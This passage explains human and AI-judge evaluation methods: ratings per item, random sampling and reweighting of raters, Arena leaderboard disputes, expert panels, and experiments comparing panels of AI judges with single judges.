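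*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) recommends the opposite split for some measures. Its simulator is based on seven datasets, six about offensive or abusive language and one of product reviews. For each item, the simulator draws an average rating and a spread from distributions fitted to the dataset, then uses them to draw K human ratings. Model A's K responses come from the same distribution as the human ratings, so A is as good as a model can be. For model B's responses, the simulator shifts the average on each item by a random amount between −ε and ε.

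The simulator then estimates the p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Since A is set up to be better, a good design should give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One measure was *mean absolute error*, the distance between the model's average response and the raters' average for each item, averaged over all items. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on this measure. The team notes that test sets with 25,000 to 50,000 ratings are rare.

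This is consistent with the variance formula, because model B's errors go up on some items and down on others. They cancel on average, so a comparison of mean scores would miss them. Detecting them requires comparing individual items, with enough ratings to estimate each item's average precisely. If ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.2 and model B is off by 0.05, the average of five ratings has a standard error of 0.09, which is too large to reveal the shift. The standard error falls to 0.04 with 25 ratings and 0.02 with 100. Once the shift is clearly visible, further repeats are a waste, and it is again better to add new items.

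The team also measured wins, the share of items on which model A's error is smaller than model B's. It concludes that this measure has the opposite trade-off and favours more items with fewer ratings each. A small change in either model's error on an item rarely changes which model's error is smaller, so averaging more ratings per item helps less.

The appendix only partly supports this conclusion. For ε = 0.1, K = 100 ratings per item gave the best results at the smallest sufficient budget on six of the seven datasets, for both win counts and mean absolute error. For ε = 0.2, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 50 for win counts and from 1 to 100 for mean absolute error. Win counts seem to need fewer ratings per item when the models are far apart, but the results don't justify a general rule of one or two.

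### Forest vs Tree

The same group then adapted the simulator to ratings that are categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe". Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used five sets of labels: toxicity labels on social media comments, the DICES-350 safety ratings, the D3code ratings of offensiveness by people from 21 countries, and answers to two questions about job-related tweets. Each item gets its own probability for every label, from a distribution fitted to one of these datasets. Human ratings and model A's responses both follow those probabilities. Model B's probabilities are

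(1 − ε) × the item's true probabilities + ε × random noise.

The total number of ratings, N × K, ranged from 100 to 50,000, and K ranged from 1 to 500. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives 100 to 50,000 as the number of items, but in the original that is the range for the total number of ratings.

The measures included accuracy, the share of items on which the model's most common response matches the raters' most common label, and *total variation*, which adds up the differences between the model's and the raters' shares for each label. For ε = 0.3, the table shows the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result and the K with the lowest p-value at that total. The number of items is the total divided by K.

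| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy: total, K, items | Total variation: total, K, items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500, K = 1, 2,500 items | 1,000, K = 120, 8 items |
| DICES-350 | 3 | 1,000, K = 1, 1,000 items | 500, K = 80, 6 items |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500, K = 2, 1,250 items | 1,000, K = 140, 7 items |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250, K = 1, 250 items | 250, K = 40, 6 items |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500, K = 100, 5 items | 250, K = 240, 1 item |

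So it is better to add items when the measure is accuracy, except with twelve categories, and to add raters when it is total variation. Pandita, Korn and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 ratings are enough on every dataset if the team picks a suitable measure and a suitable split between items and raters, which almost always means more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty add that the usual one, three or five raters are often too few.

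The last column calls for caution, because six conversations, let alone one tweet, are not enough to choose between two chatbots. A handful of items works in the simulator because it adds the same amount of noise to model B on every item. A real model might do well on most topics and badly on medical questions, and six randomly chosen items could easily include no medical ones. The simulations support collecting many ratings per item, but they can't show how few items are enough.

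The advantage of many raters also depends on how one evaluates the results. In one set of runs on the toxicity data with 2,500 ratings, total variation ranked model A ahead of model B 86% of the time with one rating per item (K = 1), 77% with K = 25 and 87% with K = 250, so a single rating per item was about as good as 250. The K that gave the narrowest confidence interval for the difference in total variation was between 1 and 8 on the five datasets.

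Accuracy fell steadily in those runs as K increased. Model A came out ahead 86% of the time at K = 1, 65% at K = 10 and 41% at K = 100, where there were only 25 items and ties counted against it. Part of the decline comes from the simulator's design, in which each model also gives K responses per item. Taking the most common response hides much of model B's noise. This does not happen with an AI judge that gives one verdict per item, so a larger K may do less harm in practice. The team has not tested its recommendations on newly collected ratings.

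### Why the totals differ so much

Most of the gap between the totals of 1,000 ratings and 25,000 to 50,000 seems to come from how far apart the simulated models are. In the tables by Homan and colleagues, the smallest total that sufficed on the toxicity data, with mean absolute error as the metric, was 10,000 ratings when ε was 0.05, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 500 when it was 0.2. Each doubling of ε cut the total by a factor of four or five, close to the usual rule that the sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

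The figure of about 1,000 comes from ε = 0.3, a large defect in which random noise makes up 30% of model B's label probabilities. The two values of ε can't be converted into each other, because one limits a shift in an average rating and the other is the share of noise mixed in. The 1,000 is also the result for the best-performing measure on each dataset, with K tuned for that measure. With accuracy as the measure, two of the five datasets needed 2,500 ratings even at ε = 0.3.

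A team comparing two versions of the same model should therefore decide the smallest difference it cares about and run a simulation for that difference, rather than treat 1,000 as a safe default.

### When the same people rate many items

The formulas and simulations so far treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice a few dozen people may do all the work, and someone who is harsh on one item is probably harsh on the next. One can split the within-item variance into a part for each rater's constant harshness, σ_r², and a remainder, σ_e². If R people share the work equally, the variance of a mean score is

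σ_b²/N + σ_r²/R + σ_e²/(N × K).

The earlier example had 1,000 items with one rating each and a within-item variance of 1.5. If differences in raters' harshness contribute 0.3 of that 1.5, the standard error is still 0.045 with 1,000 different raters, but it rises to 0.069 with 100 and to 0.18 with ten. With ten raters, adding items cannot bring it below 0.17. When two models are compared, harshness cancels out if each rater judges both, but a rater's consistent preference for one model's style does not.

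*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) examined how such habits affect the best split. Its simulator draws real ratings with replacement instead of fitting a distribution to them. Scheme S2 draws new raters for every item, which ignores who rated what. Scheme S1 draws one set of raters for all items, and the team applied it to DICES, where every rater had rated every conversation. Scheme S3 keeps the same raters within a batch of items, which suits the toxicity data because the same people rated 20 comments at a time.

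The table gives the results for mean absolute error, which here compares label shares and is therefore close to total variation.

| Data and scheme | ε = 0.3: total, best K | ε = 0.2: total, best K |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, new raters for each item (S2) | 1,000, K = 40 | 1,000, K = 80 |
| DICES, same raters for all items (S1) | 1,000, K = 100 | 2,500, K = 100 |
| Toxicity, new raters for each item (S2) | 500, K = 9 | 1,000, K = 8 |
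| Toxicity, same raters within a batch (S3) | 1,000, K = 20 | 2,500, K = 10 |

The team emphasises the increases for ε = 0.3, from 40 to 100 and from 9 to 20. The increases for ε = 0.2 are much smaller. The only values simulated above ten were 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so a move from 80 to 100 is a single step, and the best value for DICES could be above 100. There is better evidence for the increase in the budget, since tracking raters raised the total in three of the four comparisons.

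The values for the toxicity data need even more caution, because each comment has only five raters. At K = 20 the simulator counts each rater about four times, which adds no new opinions. When the team cut DICES down to five raters, its results came to resemble those for the toxicity data, so the low values of K for the toxicity data may reflect the small pool of raters more than the task.

For accuracy at ε = 0.3, tracking raters did not change the best K, which stayed at 40 for DICES and 1 for the toxicity data. In *Forest vs Tree*, however, the best K for accuracy on DICES was 1. On D3code, the two simulators gave best values of 100 and 2. They add errors to the weaker model in different ways, which may explain the conflict. In simulations, the rule that accuracy favours more items over more raters is less secure than the theorem implies.

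The increase on DICES doesn't mean that every item needs 100 ratings. When the same people rate every item, K is also the number of people in the study, so the only way to add people is to raise K. A team that can recruit more raters could give each person different items, which would add people without adding ratings per item.

### Which split suits which purpose

A team that doesn't yet know how much people disagree can start with a pilot. Dorner and Hardt support single labels, but they encourage designers of new benchmarks to collect several labels on a small sample first and use them to improve the instructions and the choice of raters. The pilot would also provide the variances for the formula.

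*AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human rater. It found that the results were more stable with more ratings per item, and that good judges passed more often when there were more label categories. Tasks with few ratings per item or only two labels therefore need more items.

| Purpose | Suggested split | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a model's mean score | One rating per item, many items, many different raters | Variance formula |
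| Find which of two models matches the majority label more often | One label per item, unless raters' errors favour the worse model | Theorem by Dorner and Hardt; simulations are mixed |
| Rank several systems | One rating per item, with the same rater for all outputs to a prompt | Riley and colleagues, for expert raters |
| Measure a classifier's exact accuracy | Several labels per item, or a correction for label errors | Dorner and Hardt |
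| Score a small, fixed set of items | Use every item, then spread the remaining ratings evenly | Variance formula |
| Compare models with the label distribution, or find errors that cancel out on average | More than 10 ratings per item, often 40 or more, on enough items to cover the important topics | Homan and colleagues; *Forest vs Tree* |
| Test an AI judge against human raters | Several ratings per item; more items if ratings are few or there are only two labels | *AltRA-Test* |
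| Learn why people disagree | Many ratings on a small pilot sample | Dorner and Hardt |

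## Choosing raters and outputs at random: surveys, open voting and expert panels

The formulas and simulations so far assume that the items and raters were drawn at random from all the prompts and people that matter. Many teams instead judge the outputs they happen to have saved and ask whichever colleagues are free. They can still calculate a standard error, but it won't account for differences between their colleagues and their users.

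### Three random draws

A company that wants to know how well a model serves its users can draw prompts at random from its logs and have the model answer each one once. If engineers choose the prompts from memory, they will probably choose striking failures. Keeping the best of several answers also distorts the result by making the model look better than it is to users, who get whatever it produces.

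Rare topics need a small change to this procedure. If 2% of requests concern medicines, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, too few to judge how well the model handles the topic. The company can randomly draw 100 medical prompts and 400 others, then give the medical average a weight of 2% in the overall score.

Randomly sampled answers show what a model usually does, but they are not enough to learn what people would like it to do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a Meta study, tested 21 models on 60 everyday prompts and used an AI judge to classify the values behind the answers. On average, only 15% of random sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional values such as religious faith. A bereaved user who would like a chatbot to mention their faith may therefore have no such answer to vote for. The share rose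 to 60% when a model wrote all four answers together and was instructed to represent diverse values. Such answers are better for learning preferences, but ratings of them don't show how satisfied users are with the model's normal behaviour.

The variance formula for a fixed team showed that adding items cannot remove the error caused by having too few raters. Suppose raters use a five-point scale and their leniency has a variance of 0.1, so that a typical rater scores about 0.3 points above or below the average. With five raters, differences in leniency add 0.1/5 = 0.02 to the variance of the mean score. With 200 raters, they add 0.0005, the same amount that sampling 1,000 items added in the earlier example, where items had a variance of 0.5. If 1,000 items are scored by only five raters, the choice of raters adds 40 times as much variance as the choice of items.

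This calculation is optimistic if the five raters are not a random draw, since five engineers from one team may all like terse answers.

Outputs should also be assigned to raters at random. If one person scores all of model A's outputs and another scores all of model B's, the difference in their leniency is added to the measured difference between the models. This leniency difference has a variance of 0.2, or a standard error of 0.45 points. Two equally good models would appear to differ by at least that much about a third of the time, even with a million outputs each. Random assignment among many raters shrinks this error, and having the same rater score both models' answers cancels it. The order of the two answers should also be random because of position bias.

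Letting raters write their own prompts makes the items realistic, but the prompts are then not randomly assigned to raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded conversations between 1,500 people and 21 chatbots, and found that older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. If older people rank a model lower, they may dislike its manner, or it may be bad at travel advice. The paper gives the example of a model that knows little about aliens and would rank lower if men asked about aliens more often.

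### Self-selection and reweighting

Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B prefer model X to model Y. On an open voting site, 80% of voters come from group A, so X gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of the votes and wins. If the population is split evenly between the two groups, only 45% of it prefers X, so X should lose.

Extra votes do not help. With a million votes, the site would report 54% with a margin of error of 0.1 points and still have the wrong winner. A random sample of 400 people would put Y ahead about 97% of the time.

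If the site knows each voter's group, it can weight each vote by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the voters, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. X's weighted share is then 45%, as it should be. Reweighting makes the result somewhat less precise, because a few votes now carry a lot of weight. The usual approximation divides the number of votes by the average squared weight to get the number of equally weighted votes that would be as precise. Here that average is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.56, so 1,000 weighted votes are about as precise as 640 equally weighted ones.

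Reweighting only works if the people who vote in each group have the same tastes as those who don't. Suppose half of each group are enthusiasts who use chatbots all day. In group A, 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others prefer X, and in group B, 50% and 10% do, so the group averages are still 60% and 30%. If nine voters in ten are enthusiasts, X's share among voters is 76% in group A and 46% in group B. Giving the groups equal weight now produces 61% instead of the true 45%. The site could not detect this mistake from the votes alone. It would have to ask voters how much they use chatbots and know how common enthusiasts are in the population, which no census records.

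Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used an advanced form of reweighting for HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the recruitment company Prolific. Their model gives each chatbot a general score θ and adds an adjustment u for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. It then averages the adjustments using the groups' census shares w:

population score = θ + (1/√3) × (Σ w u_age + Σ w u_ethnicity + Σ w u_politics).

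The factor 1/√3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment. Because the model only adds the adjustments together, it cannot represent, for example, a taste that older Republicans have but other older people and other Republicans do not. It also does not adjust for gender, education or income, which the team lists as possible extensions.

### Surveys that recruited raters by design

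A team can recruit the right mix of people from the start instead of correcting the sample afterwards. PRISM did this in late 2023, with chatbots that are now obsolete. Meta's study has two samples that are easy to confuse: a national survey, and a group of paid annotators who produced its Community Alignment dataset. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked members of the public to rank answers so that the company could compare their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

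| Survey | Who took part | Size | Who chose the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Prolific participants; UK and US samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and balanced quotas for other regions | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | Participants |
| Meta's national survey | Nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by YouGov | 15,000 people | Researchers; each person saw 20 of 60 at random |
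| Community Alignment | Paid annotators from the same five countries; a subset of 2,215 is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 3,603 people, 233,319 comparisons | Both |
| HUMAINE (Petrova and colleagues) | Prolific participants from 22 age, ethnic and political groups in the UK and US | 23,404 people, 28 models | Participants |
| OpenAI | People in 19 countries who could read English, about a third of them in the US | About 1,000 people | OpenAI |

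None of these samples is strictly random. Prolific and YouGov recruit from people who have signed up for studies, so even a sample that matches the census on age and ethnicity may differ from the population in other ways. Quotas share this weakness with reweighting. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM as a whole still skews White, Western and educated, and the Meta team avoids calling its balanced annotators representative.

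HUMAINE has the best evidence that groups rank models differently. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a French model, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

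Some of that movement must be noise. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, only five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of models. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small errors in their scores can move them several places. But noise would affect the ethnic and political groups too, so the larger shift for age is probably real. It may partly reflect what older people talk about, because participants chose their own topics.

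When researchers look at smaller groups of raters, they have fewer votes for each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a larger version of the HUMAINE data and kept only 15 models so that each group would have enough comparisons. The smallest ethnic group it lists still has only 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair of models.

PRISM's rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B gained seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B lost seven in Asia. These are the largest changes among many combinations of model and region, so some of them are probably flukes. PRISM also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were so noisy that any of the top ten models could plausibly come first.

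Meta's national survey compared people with models rather than ranking models by group. Participants chose among four answers to each prompt, three of which the researchers had curated to represent opposing values and a compromise between them. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 models clustered in one corner of the value space, and the range of values in their English answers covered only 41% of people's scores. Because the researchers picked answers that would divide people, the survey can't show how often ordinary answers divide them. Random choices may also account for part of the spread in people's scores. Each person's score on a value dimension probably rests on about seven choices, and people who picked at random among the three curated answers would still have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

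OpenAI found that participants agreed with an AI ranker that applied its Model Spec about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company did not publish results by group, and groups could have differed widely. The average would be 80% if, for example, three quarters of participants agreed with the ranker 90% of the time and the rest agreed 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the answers and that the English requirement introduced selection bias.

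The choice of raters can change which model a developer would pick. Kirk and colleagues drew small groups of people from PRISM's US sample, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much everybody else in the sample liked that model. Groups of ten chose worse models than groups of 100. Groups of 100 men also chose worse models for the whole population than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 White people chose slightly better models for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not White. A demographically narrow panel can therefore choose a model that does well on average but is worse for a minority. No panel could have chosen a model that pleased everybody, since even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

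### Open voting on Arena

Arena, a public leaderboard, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. On its second anniversary, LMArena reported more than three million votes on over 400 public models.

Open voting is cheap, and the prompts are new and come from people who wanted an answer. But the voters aren't a random sample. Arena's *FAQ* invites everyone to take part and to vote as often as they like. If 1,000 people vote once and ten people vote 100 times each, those ten cast half the votes. The FAQ also says that more votes make the leaderboard "more reliable and representative". More votes do reduce noise, but extra votes from the same group of people would not make the leaderboard more representative.

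Arena reweights its data only to correct for how often each model appears. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does not describe any weighting based on who votes.

The best-known critique of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), examined two million votes and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had ten. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

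Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the two confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a company that can publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

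The paper and Arena disagree about the size of the benefit. The paper's simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. On the usual scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores would exceed the average by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points.

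Private testing can also help a company find a version that Arena's voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't all luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence if Arena's voters resemble the model's eventual users. Otherwise, the company has chosen the model that suits the voters, which may not be the one that suits its users.

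The paper also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. Their models appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while those of Reka, a smaller company, never exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. It also disputed a claim that open models account for only 8.8% of the data, putting the figure at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the paper counts fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from models whose weights are public, with another 29.7%. Together they account for 38.6%.

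Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data to show that access to this data matters. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that the benchmark uses 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that human voters would prefer the new model.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the field on his blog, complained that Arena's first replies ignored the incentive to cherry-pick. Arena's current policy only partly addresses the problem. Companies can still test several versions in private and learn the results, and Arena does not publish the scores of the versions they abandon, although Singh and colleagues had demanded that it do so. When a company releases a model it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes reduce the error due to luck, so if a score is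 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena adds 3,000 new ones with equal weight, about 5.5 points of the error remain.

Recruited raters and Arena's voters seem to produce different rankings. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and Arena data, OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM and some small open models did better. The type of rater may not be the reason, because PRISM also steered people towards controversial topics and asked the models to keep their answers under about 50 words. A fair test would show recruited raters the same prompts and answers that Arena's voters saw.

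### Outputs that need experts

Random sampling measures what a population thinks, so it doesn't help identify the better output when most of the population is wrong. If 70% of people would prefer a fluent answer with a dangerous drug dose to a clumsy one with the right dose, so will 70% of a random sample of 1,000, give or take about 3 points. A larger sample makes the wrong verdict more certain, as it does with Condorcet's voters when they are usually wrong.

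Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so profits when people distrust free votes, makes this objection to Arena. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One of the winning answers contained an invented fact about *The Wizard of Oz*. As a baseline, human raters on MT-Bench disagreed with one another on 37% of comparisons. Arena's operators have reported good agreement between its voters and expert raters.

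HUMAINE provides more neutral evidence that some qualities are hard for the public to judge. Participants rated two models as tied 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% when asked for an overall winner. The models may have been equally safe, or people chatting about sports and recipes may have seen nothing to reveal a difference. Either way, a safety team would learn little from such votes.

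Experts are worth their price when lay raters share a large enough bias. Suppose an expert rating costs ten times as much as a lay rating, both have a variance of 2, and only the lay raters share a bias, b. A budget that buys 100 expert ratings would also buy 1,000 lay ratings. The expected squared error of the average is 0.02 for the experts and b² + 0.002 for the lay raters, so the experts are the better choice if b is larger than about 0.13 points. A team can estimate b by having both groups judge the same random sample of outputs.

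One expert is not enough, because experts also disagree, as the translators studied by Riley and colleagues did on single documents. A fixed team of three specialists therefore has the same problem as a fixed team of three crowd workers, and the specialists' shared training may give them a common bias.

The remedy is to choose the experts at random. For medication advice, a team could split the official register of pharmacists into hospital and community pharmacists and draw names at random from each group. It would then assign the outputs at random among those who accept, hide the names of the models, and give some outputs to two or more pharmacists to measure how much they disagree. If outputs call for different specialties, the team can assign them at random within each specialty.

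One advantage of a small pool is that the team can recruit much of it, which reduces the variance from leniency. If only 40 people are qualified and the team recruits R of them, that variance is (0.1/R) × (1 − R/40). Recruiting 20 gives 0.0025, half of what 20 people from a very large pool would give, and recruiting all 40 gives zero.

Subject experts do not necessarily understand users. For example, a pharmacist can check the dose in an answer but may not notice that a worried parent wouldn't understand it. It often makes sense to ask experts whether an output is correct and a random sample of users whether it is clear and useful. The two results should be reported separately, because a single combined score would hide disagreements like the one between safety experts and ordinary raters in DICES.

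### Cost, non-response and inattentive raters

Recruited raters are affordable for most evaluations. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, and the typical task took about 15 minutes, so one comparison cost about £2.25 and 1,000 would cost about £2,250 before fees. PRISM paid the same rate, but its tasks took 70 minutes on average, so each person was paid about £10.50. Meta's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At those rates, a 15-minute comparison would cost between $7 and $22.50.

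Random selection loses much of its value if most of the people selected do not take part. The bias equals the share who don't respond multiplied by the difference between the average answers of those who respond and those who don't. Suppose a team invites 1,000 randomly chosen users and 300 accept. If 55% of them prefer model X but only 45% of the others would, the survey result is 55% when the true figure is 48%, so the wrong model wins. Inviting more people would not change this. The team can shorten the task, pay more and send reminders to raise the response rate. It can also put extra effort into reaching a random subset of the people who ignored the first invitation, to see whether their answers differ. It should at least publish the response rate.

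Eligibility rules can have the same effect before anyone receives an invitation. PRISM and OpenAI's survey both excluded people who could not read English, so neither can represent the whole population of most countries they covered. Meta's survey avoided this by having professionals translate its prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

Raters who click at random pull the result towards a tie. If 10% of raters do this, a true preference of 60% will appear as 59%. The preferred model still wins, but the gap is smaller and harder to detect. Raters who always pick the answer on the left do more damage if one model always appears there. Randomising the order makes their votes equivalent to random clicks. If inattention is more common in one group, that group's preferences will also appear weaker than they are.

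HUMAINE used an AI model to watch for one-word messages and pasted text, and removed people after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of participants. The low figure does not prove that raters voted carefully, because the filter checked only what they typed. Meta addressed the quality of judgments more directly, with a training phase, attention tests and human checks of the reasons annotators gave for their choices.

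Strict filters can also make a balanced sample unbalanced. If an attention test removes 5% of younger raters and 20% of older ones, perhaps because the interface is confusing, the remaining sample has too few older raters. After removing people, the team should compare the sample with its targets again and recruit replacements from the groups that lost the most.

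## Experiments comparing panels of AI judges with single judges

AI judges cost so little per verdict that a team can ask several about every item. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether such a panel agrees with people more closely than a single judge does. Panels have usually done better than their average member but have seldom beaten their best member by much.

### How to run a panel

The team first chooses three or more judges, preferably from different developers, in the hope that their biases will differ. It should leave out any model that wrote some of the outputs, because a model may favor its own.

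Each judge receives the same prompt, which makes the verdicts comparable, but one prompt can suit some judges better than others. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" considerably improved its agreement with people but severely reduced GPT-3.5's.

If the items are pairs of answers, each judge sees every pair in both orders, so a panel of three needs six calls per pair. The team can count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. No judge sees another's verdict.

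The team then combines the verdicts by a rule it chose beforehand. Majority vote works for labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". For scores from 1 to 5, the mean is more practical because three judges may give three different scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends high confidence when three judges agree, medium confidence when they split two to one, and low confidence when all three differ. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) warns that models that share a misconception will agree on a wrong verdict.

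Finally, the team compares the panel and each of its members with the same human labels. Agreement among the judges cannot replace this step. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) justifies its panel of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by removing one judge at a time. Without Gemini, the other two agreed on 88.9% of verdicts, so Gemini's vote could decide only the remaining 11.1%. Removing either of the others left more ties, and the paper concludes that all three judges are worth keeping. But a deciding vote can be wrong, and measuring how often that happens requires human labels.

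### Three small models against GPT-4

Verga's team at the AI developer Cohere made panels popular. Others had tried using several judges in 2023, but only with large models and pairwise comparisons. Verga's team compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three small, cheap models: Cohere's own Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5.

In the first experiment, each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Cohere's annotators did the same task. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the annotators on three sets of questions. The last row gives the results for a program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the model's answer.

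| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Text matching | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but voting accounts for little of the difference. On Natural Questions, the panel scored 0.136 higher than GPT-4 and Haiku alone scored 0.122 higher, so adding the other two judges contributed only 0.014. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel.

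The prompt was also partly responsible for GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions, where even the text-matching program did better. The team suspects that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge of the subject instead of comparing the two answers. Its kappa ranged from 0.518 to 0.725 across six versions of the prompt. The best version, which told it not to overthink, closed nearly three quarters of the gap to the panel.

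In the second experiment, the judges compared models' answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena with a fixed GPT-4 answer to each prompt, and the team ranked the models by the results. The panel's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with Arena's own, compared with 0.883 each for Haiku and GPT-3.5 and 0.817 for GPT-4. The published values are consistent with a ranking of nine models. If there were nine, the panel put 32 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as Arena, Haiku 31 and GPT-4 30. These differences are too small to prove much.

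The evidence that the panel reduced bias is better. For two sets of harder questions, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge assigned to a model with the annotators' figure. The differences varied least for the panel, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and most for GPT-3.5, at 6.1. On one of the two sets, the judges overrated their own answers more than those of other models. Voting weakens this bias because the other two judges do not share it.

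The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time, and any one of its members would have cost even less.

### Later tests

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger panel on a question of taste: where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. Each item consists of two versions of an answer that differ only in the advertisement's position. A person chose version A, version B or a tie on six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. The AI judges tried to predict these choices. The table shows the percentage they predicted correctly, first for advertisements marked as sponsored and then for unmarked ones.

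| Judge | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges | 46.42 | 48.68 |
| Best single judge | 48.14 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50.32 (GPT-5.4) |
| Majority of the eight judges | 47.87 | 50.43 |
| Small judge trained on human choices | 50.54 | 55.76 |

The other six judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Single judges' scores have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the panel and the best judge did equally well.

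All the percentages look low, partly because each one compares a judge with a single person. The dataset has 18,576 human answers, one for each question (258 conversations × six pairs × six questions × two conditions). Since people disagree on these questions, no judge could score 100%, and nobody measured how well one person would predict another's choices.

Most of the judges shared preferences that people lacked, which limited how much voting helped. Seven of the eight favoured an advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it was marked. People preferred the end only when the advertisement was marked; when it was unmarked, they preferred it late in the answer itself. Six of the eight judges also tended to prefer whichever version came second in their overall preferences.

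Another panel did clearly better than its members. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), five judges each accepted or rejected answers, and the panel accepted an answer if at least three judges did. For answers from one model, the panel told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96, where guessing would give 0.5, while its members scored 0.90 to 0.94. For answers from a second model, the panel scored 0.90 and its members 0.82 to 0.87.

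The improvement could matter when a developer uses the verdicts as training rewards. When thresholds were set so that the panel and the single judges accepted equal numbers of wrong answers, the panel rejected 16% of the first model's right answers, compared with 26% to 29% for single judges. For the second model, the panel rejected 30% and single judges rejected 41% to 43%. The researchers did not train a model with the panel at this setting, so its effect on training is unknown.

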